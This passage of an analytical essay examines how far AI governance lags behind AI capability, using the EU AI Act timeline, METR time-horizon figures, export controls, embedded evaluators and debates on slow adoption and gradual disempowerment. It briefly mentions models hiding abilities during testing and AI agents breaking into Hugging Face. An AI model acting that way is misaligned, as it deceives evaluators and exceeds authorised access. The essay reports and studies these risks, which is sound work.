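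The high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect six days earlier and postponed them. According to the National Law Review, stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education and law enforcement, now have until 2 December 2027. AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery has until 2 August 2028.

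The proposal took 1,198 days to enter into force. METR's long-run trend has the time horizon doubling about every 197 days, so in that time it would have grown by a factor of

2^(1,198/197) ≈ 2^6.08 ≈ 68

The same calculation for the later dates gives:

| From the proposal in April 2021 to | Days | Growth of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into force, August 2024 | 1,198 | 68-fold |
| Original date for high-risk duties, August 2026 | 1,929 | about 890-fold |
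| New date for stand-alone systems, December 2027 | 2,416 | about 4,900-fold |
| New date for AI in products, August 2028 | 2,660 | about 11,600-fold |

The last two rows assume that the trend continues, and all four cover only software tasks. A program that ranks job applicants did not become 68 times better while lawmakers debated the Act, and a duty to keep records or have a person supervise the program remains relevant even when AI can write longer programs. So the figures show how much the technology changed in the meantime, not how obsolete the law is.

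The drafting history of the EU's AI Act is better evidence that AI laws can become outdated. The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during the negotiations, and lawmakers included such rules in the final Act. The rules began to apply 32 months after ChatGPT's release. That is slow, but if the EU had passed the Act within a year of proposing it, the Act would probably not have included these rules.

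Administrative problems caused most of the delay to the high-risk duties. CMS reports that technical standards and official guidance were late and that member states were slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the Act. Companies cannot easily comply with duties without being told how to meet them. Passing the law sooner would not have helped much with these problems.

The EU amended the Act much faster than it wrote it. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. Talks failed on 29 April 2026, and negotiators reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. The amendment was in force about eight months after the proposal. An approaching deadline can evidently make European lawmakers move quickly, though this amendment postponed most of the duties. The 16-month postponement for stand-alone systems is long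 enough for the time horizon to grow 5.5-fold at the long-run rate, or 13-fold at the rate since 2023.

### Faster responses

Other measures have taken much less time:

| Response | Counted from | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's order against ChatGPT, March 2023 | A data leak at OpenAI | 10 days |
| The same order | ChatGPT's release | 4 months |
| US export rule covering slightly slower AI chips, October 2023 | Nvidia's announcement of such a chip for China | 11 months |
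| US export rule on remote use of chips, November 2026 | The first broad AI chip controls, October 2022 | 4 years and 1 month |
| EU ban on "nudification" apps, December 2026 | The scandal over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok | 11 months |

On 20 March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing data about people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The service returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had explained more clearly how it used personal data and given people a way to object. The authority could act quickly because the EU's data protection law, which had applied since 2018, allowed emergency orders. But it did not announce the result of its full investigation until December 2024, almost 21 months after the order.

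US officials can also change export controls without waiting for Congress, but they can still be slow to close gaps. In October 2022 they restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia announced a slightly slower chip for Chinese customers the next month, which officials didn't restrict until October 2023. Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, the US has required a licence for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An interim final rule can take effect before the agency has considered public comments, which saves months, but the gap this one closed had existed for four years.

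The EU's nudification ban was part of the Omnibus that postponed the high-risk duties. According to Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, the ban covers AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban came 11 months after the Grok scandal, which is quick for a law that needed the agreement of the European Parliament and member states.

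The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long had the power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It began a probe of AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The probe has not yet produced a ruling. Under the strict definition, governance lag ends only when an institution can deal with the consequences, so the lag continues in this case.

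Italy and the United States acted quickly mostly because they already had the authority to do so. The nudification ban did not rest on existing authority, but it was narrow, so lawmakers did not have to agree on what counts as dangerous AI in general. Few people were willing to defend the product, and anyone could understand the harm in a fake nude photograph of a real person, whereas people have to be persuaded of the danger in a model that might help with a cyberattack next year. The technology was new but the harm was familiar, which is close to the conditions under which *Social Control of Technological Risks* found that regulation works.

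Those conditions are least likely to hold for the most dangerous systems. If a model hides an ability during testing, the public won't see it and a data protection authority may have no reason to step in. Institutions' quickest responses are therefore weak evidence of how they would cope with a new kind of danger.

### International calls for action

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He said that governments too often "are playing catch-up", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses. The next day, he told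 the Security Council that AI was changing societies faster than institutions could adapt.

The UN rarely acts within a year. In September 2024, its members agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on how to govern it. The Dialogue first met in July 2026, more than 21 months later. Setting up a forum for discussion is also much easier than agreeing on rules. On the opening day, the panel warned that safeguards were failing to keep pace with AI's capabilities (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*, 2026).

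The effort to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons is a worse precedent. In 2023 Guterres asked countries to conclude one by 2026. In his November speech to the Security Council, he was still urging them to begin negotiations, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to pursue the AI framework. Even if countries meet the framework's deadline, by then the time horizon will have grown about 3.6-fold at the long-run rate, or about sevenfold at the rate since 2023.

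Smaller groups can agree sooner because they leave out the countries and companies that object. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts could still help governments respond to incidents they might not otherwise hear about.

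### Evaluators inside the companies

Independent evaluators who work inside AI companies could shorten observational lag, the time before an institution can see a change. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own employees. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), compares them to the examiners whom US bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

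METR published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration within weeks of finishing its earlier work at the company. Researchers who could study only public models might have missed the change for months.

When bank examiners find a risky practice, their agency can order the bank to stop it. METR can publish a warning, but it can't make Anthropic do anything, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. Evaluators therefore let institutions learn of problems sooner, but a government still needs the legal power to act on the findings.

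### Rules designed to act sooner

Legislators can save time by giving an agency powers before it needs them. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can add to the list of high-risk uses without proposing a new law, as long as neither the Parliament nor the member states object. But the more a law leaves to officials, the less say voters have in what it covers, and courts may later rule that the officials went too far.

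Another approach is to set a threshold that triggers duties automatically. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. This is quick because a company knows how much computation it has used before anyone has tested the model. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of 2.8 each year, a model as capable as one that just met the threshold in August 2024 would need only about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations by August 2026, and its developer would not have to notify the Commission. The Commission can change the threshold, but it has to do so repeatedly to keep up with better algorithms.

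A threshold based on what a model can do wouldn't age in the same way, but it has to be low enough to leave time to respond. Suppose, for illustration, that AI becomes dangerous when it can finish tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 hours, and that a government needs 18 months to prepare. If the length of the tasks AI can finish doubles every 131 days, it will grow 18-fold in that time. The threshold should therefore be about nine hours, even though models at that level would still seem fairly harmless. *Artificial Canaries*, a chapter on how to anticipate AI's effects, recommends looking for such early warning signs, partly to give the public time to discuss what it wants from AI.

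Whether a model has crossed a capability threshold also depends on who is judging. Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven acceleration left so much room for judgement that the company declared it met almost four months after the point at which METR thinks Anthropic's models may have crossed it. A law could reduce this problem by letting an independent body decide when a threshold has been met.

Governments can also control computing power, which both slows the technology and speeds up the response. Large data centres are easy to find and need scarce chips, which makes them somewhat like nuclear power stations. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese company Moonshot would expect the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to advanced chips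 abroad. Such a delay would help a slow regulator more than most procedural improvements. It would be temporary, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, and it would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

### The case against haste

Rules that officials can write quickly are also easy to get wrong and to undo. In January 2025, the US government issued a rule to control exports of AI chips to most of the world. The next administration dropped it in May, two days before companies had to comply. That administration also imposed a licence requirement in April on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier export controls, then said in July that it would grant the licences. Companies can't rely on rules that last only months when they plan data centres that take years to build, and other governments have little reason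 to copy such rules.

Hurried regulators may also rely too heavily on the companies they regulate, because nobody else knows as much about the newest models. In September 2026, President Trump brought together technology executives who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Governments can reach such a deal much faster than they can pass a law, largely because it requires little that companies haven't already accepted.

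Delaying regulation doesn't prevent lobbying. AI Law Wiki reports that the Omnibus exempted AI in machinery from part of the AI Act after lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. This happened five years after the European Commission proposed the Act. Collingridge's dilemma implies that lobbying gets stronger with time, as more companies come to depend on a technology.

Whether to act early depends on how much harm a mistaken rule would do and how much harm AI would do during the wait. Suppose a rule written today has a 40% chance of being wrong, and a rule written next year has a 20% chance. If a wrong rule does 10 units of harm to society, the expected harm from a mistake is 4 units for a rule written now and 2 units for one written next year. Acting now is better if AI would do more than 2 units of harm during that year. If the law makes the rule easy to correct, so that a wrong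 one does only 5 units of harm, that threshold falls to 1 unit.

A rule with an expiry date or a compulsory review therefore needs less evidence behind it than a permanent one. The same reasoning applies to using AI. A benefits office that keeps enough trained staff to work without its AI system can reasonably try the system early, but an office that lays those staff off should wait for better evidence.

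## Does slow adoption give institutions time to adapt?

If AI takes decades to spread through hospitals, courts and workplaces, institutions have far more time to adapt than the speed of AI research suggests. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025.

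They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society profoundly but gradually. They expect AI's largest economic and social effects to take decades, even if its abilities keep growing quickly. They think most of AI's benefits and harms come from using it, so the pace of adoption matters more than the pace of research.

### From a model to its effects

Their argument separates four stages. The examples below come from Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank.

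| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods | Large language models | The cost of computing power, and researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn methods into products | An AI code editor | Making products reliable, and learning what workplaces know but never write down |
| Early adoption | People start using the products | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Habits, and the time it takes to learn |
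| Adaptation | Organisations, norms and laws change | Extreme personalisation | Coordination between many people, and old rules |

Where mistakes can cause serious harm, safety concerns slow every stage after the first. Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

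Narayanan and Kapoor also compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and new data, but this took more than two decades because developers could not freely test unsafe cars on public roads.

Organisations are slow to adopt AI even when safety isn't at stake. The OECD's *The goals and practices of institutions supporting the diffusion of artificial intelligence* draws on interviews with institutions that help firms adopt AI. They report that managers are unsure whether it will pay and underestimate how much of the firm must change. Many firms also lack skilled staff and usable data, and unclear regulation deters some.

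### How electricity reached the factory

The main precedent is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in a 1990 paper. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet in 1900 there was little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, according to Antoine Buteau's summary of David's work, *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) puts the share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

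Productivity growth took just as long to pick up. American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

Factory owners had good reasons to wait. A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one engine, through shafts and belts that reached every floor. At first, owners often just used electric motors to turn sections of the same shafts. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines on a single floor in the order the work required. That usually meant constructing a new building, and it didn't pay to replace an old one that still worked. Power also became much cheaper after political changes freed electricity companies from regulation by individual towns and let them build regional networks, so slow institutions contributed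 to the delay.

This history supports Narayanan and Kapoor's central point that businesses must reorganise before they benefit from a new technology. It is a weaker guide to how long those benefits will take to arrive with AI, because a law firm can adopt AI without a new building. The benefits of later technologies have also spread sooner. An IMF article (2025) describes the productivity gains from computing as unprecedented in speed and size compared with the early impact of steam.

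### Testing the theory on current figures

Figures on AI use point in different directions:

| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Fits slow diffusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users of ChatGPT | 800 million (October 2025) | 1.2 billion (September 2026) | No |
| Monthly users of Google's Gemini app | 650 million (autumn 2025) | 1 billion (October 2026) | No |
| Share of work done with AI | 0.5–3.5% of hours (August 2024) | 5.7% of tasks (end of 2025) | Partly |
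| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | About $30 billion, including xAI (end of 2025) | $100 billion (July 2026) | No |
| That revenue as a share of the US economy | 0.1% | 0.3% | Yes |
| US white-collar jobs | About 32.6 million (April 2023) | About 31.9 million (2026) | Unclear |

Alphabet says the Gemini app gained 350 million users in a year to pass 1 billion, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. OpenAI's latest user numbers are in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Narayanan and Kapoor think such numbers are misleading. In their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, they wrote in September 2025 that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new feature overnight, but its effect depends on how much they use it and for what. Almost a year after reasoning models arrived in ChatGPT, fewer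 than 1% of users used one on any given day.

The share of work done with AI is a better measure. The estimate for August 2024 implied that AI had raised labour productivity by about 0.25% for every 1% of work hours in which people used it. At the same ratio, using AI for 5.7% of work would raise productivity by about 1.4%, a valuable gain but far smaller than that of an industrial revolution.

That share also allows a rough comparison with electricity, assuming the odds that a worker uses AI for a given task keep growing as they did between August 2024 and the end of 2025. Workers would then use AI for half of all tasks by mid-2029 if the 2024 share was 2%, the middle of the range, or by early 2033 if it was 3.5%, the top. Those dates are about 7 and 10 years after ChatGPT's release, whereas electricity took 38 years from the first generating stations to supply half of factory power. Two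 measurements, one of hours and the other of tasks, are too few for a forecast, but they suggest that "decades" is too long for this stage of adoption, even if the reorganisation that follows takes longer.

Revenue is the hardest figure to reconcile with slow diffusion. It more than tripled in about seven months, while the number of ChatGPT users grew by half in a year. The average customer must therefore be spending much more, which suggests heavier use. But much of the spending may come from a few kinds of work, such as programming.

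The evidence on jobs is harder to interpret. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The report found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs, or about 4.5%, than it would have if the 2005–2019 trend had continued. The rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs since April 2023. The white-collar shortfall comes mostly from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

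AI is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because white-collar employment began to fall when few people used AI at work. The researchers also point to higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Job advertisements are a better clue to AI's effect. In industries that use AI widely, the share of postings that were entry-level in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while it hardly changed across the whole economy.

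AI may also affect pay before it affects employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a white paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in the occupations where workers used AI most, but no detectable effect on employment. There is a precedent in the early Industrial Revolution, when real wages stagnated for decades while output per worker rose, according to the IMF article. A government that watches only the unemployment rate could miss both slower hiring and slower wage growth.

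### The argument in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor still defend their framework, but they now put more emphasis on the conditions under which it holds. In his keynote talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) calls it correct unless a discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement. He doesn't expect any lab milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work. A year earlier, he and Kapoor had conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI learned to improve itself.

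Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. That gap is compatible with METR's estimate for Anthropic, which is based mainly on well-specified tasks.

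"AI as Normal Technology" predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. AI systems have since roughly matched superforecasters. This doesn't refute the prediction, but AI systems could not improve much further without proving it wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues also write that institutions "need serious reforms to keep serving their purpose". For example, if AI discovers drugs faster, patients won't benefit much while clinical trials still take years, so the researchers want to find ways to speed up testing. This creates a tension in their argument, because the obstacles that delay AI's benefits often also give institutions time to adapt. A government that removes those obstacles gives up some of that time.

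### Harms that need no wide adoption

Slow adoption does not protect institutions when one person with the right tool can do the damage. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of flaws, but at that rate, doubling the number of flaws raises the number exploited from roughly 700 to 1,400.

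Repairs can lag far behind discoveries. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% of the total had been fixed. Large companies can do better. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security.

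In cybersecurity, slow adoption helps attackers. An attacker needs to adopt AI only once, but a fix protects people only after the owner of each machine installs it. On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had reported after AI-assisted audits. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Five days after the fixes came out, SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation, so defenders coped in this case, but partly by restricting public access to their services.

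AI companies can also skip most of the usual stages of adoption. A lab that trains a better coding model can give it to its own engineers the same day, without persuading customers or passing a safety inspection. AI began to speed up AI research in this way while most other professions still used it lightly. The EU's AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, so regulators may not see much of this use.

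Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that a better model in a lab still has to go through every other stage before it changes a hospital. But those stages don't delay harms that start in the lab. In July, agents that no customer had adopted broke into Hugging Face.

### Gradual disempowerment

Competition may also push institutions to adopt AI before they can supervise it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society this way even if no AI system seizes power.

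They start from the observation that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on people. Workers receive about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so companies need people as both staff and customers. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and serve in the army, and even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. The argument then runs as follows:

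1. AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most mental work, including making decisions.
2. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't, and countries feel the same pressure from their rivals.
3. As wages shrink as a share of the economy, people have less to spend and less to gain from a strike.
4. Governments raise more of their money from AI profits and need fewer human officials and soldiers, so ignoring citizens costs them less.
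5. Companies that profit from automation use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion in favour of more of it.

Oil states offer some support for the fourth step. Governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army.

Remedies in one area can cause problems in another. If the state pays people an income to replace their wages, they can still buy what they need, but they become dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

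The process works even if adoption is slow. Slow adoption may make it harder to resist, because each step looks sensible and the economy may be booming throughout.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose work or status can organise against the cause, and many historical trends have reversed. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect companies and states to get better at overcoming it. Jedlička's objection is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but he expects major social conflict instead, which the mere anticipation of advanced AI could set off.

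In reply to the second step, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that races to cut corners on safety were common in steamboats, meatpacking and early aviation, and ended when regulation made companies pay for the harm they caused. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo has outlasted Cruise, which lost its licence. This is a strong answer for companies that share a regulator. It doesn't apply to races between states, which have no regulator above them, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis.

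The first step is also open to doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move into specifying and supervising what AI does. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* that even AGI would not make a truly "post-human bureaucracy" possible. Labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century, through electrification and computing. A steady fall in that share would be early evidence that Kulveit and colleagues are right.

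### Can AI speed up institutions?

Governments can use AI too, and in weather forecasting it has already given them more time. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. Three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's model are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). An extra day helps officials deciding whether to evacuate a coast. Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* reports that the model also predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts in the 2026 season up to 6 September, by up to 30% at five days.

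Weather forecasting suits AI unusually well, because forecasters soon find out whether a forecast was right and can learn when to trust the model. The gains from AI in office work are less certain. In a British government trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant and reported that it saved them 26 minutes a day on average. The Department for Business and Trade separately evaluated its own use of Copilot and found no evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive.

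AI also speeds up only part of what a government does. The EU's AI Act took 1,198 days to go from proposal to entry into force. If analysis and drafting took a quarter of that time, an AI that did both instantly would have saved about 300 days, and the negotiations would still have taken about 900. Governments could save more time by letting AI make the decisions, but that is the handover Kulveit and colleagues warn about.

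### Where slow adoption buys time

Slow adoption gives institutions the most time to adapt to changes that require many organisations to rearrange their work. These include most of AI's effects on employment, medicine, education and the courts. If workers come to use AI for half of their tasks between 2029 and 2033, governments will have a few years to prepare for the effects on jobs. That may be long enough to pass one law on the scale of the AI Act, but hardly long enough to replace it if it fails.

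Slow adoption gives institutions little extra time to prepare for cyberattacks and other harms that a few people can cause, and almost none to prepare for accidents inside AI companies. Institutions need powers and defences in place before these harms and accidents happen.

When institutions hand decisions to AI gradually, they have time to respond but no obvious moment to do so. They can create one by specifying in advance which decisions a person must make and by checking how often officials overrule the AI.
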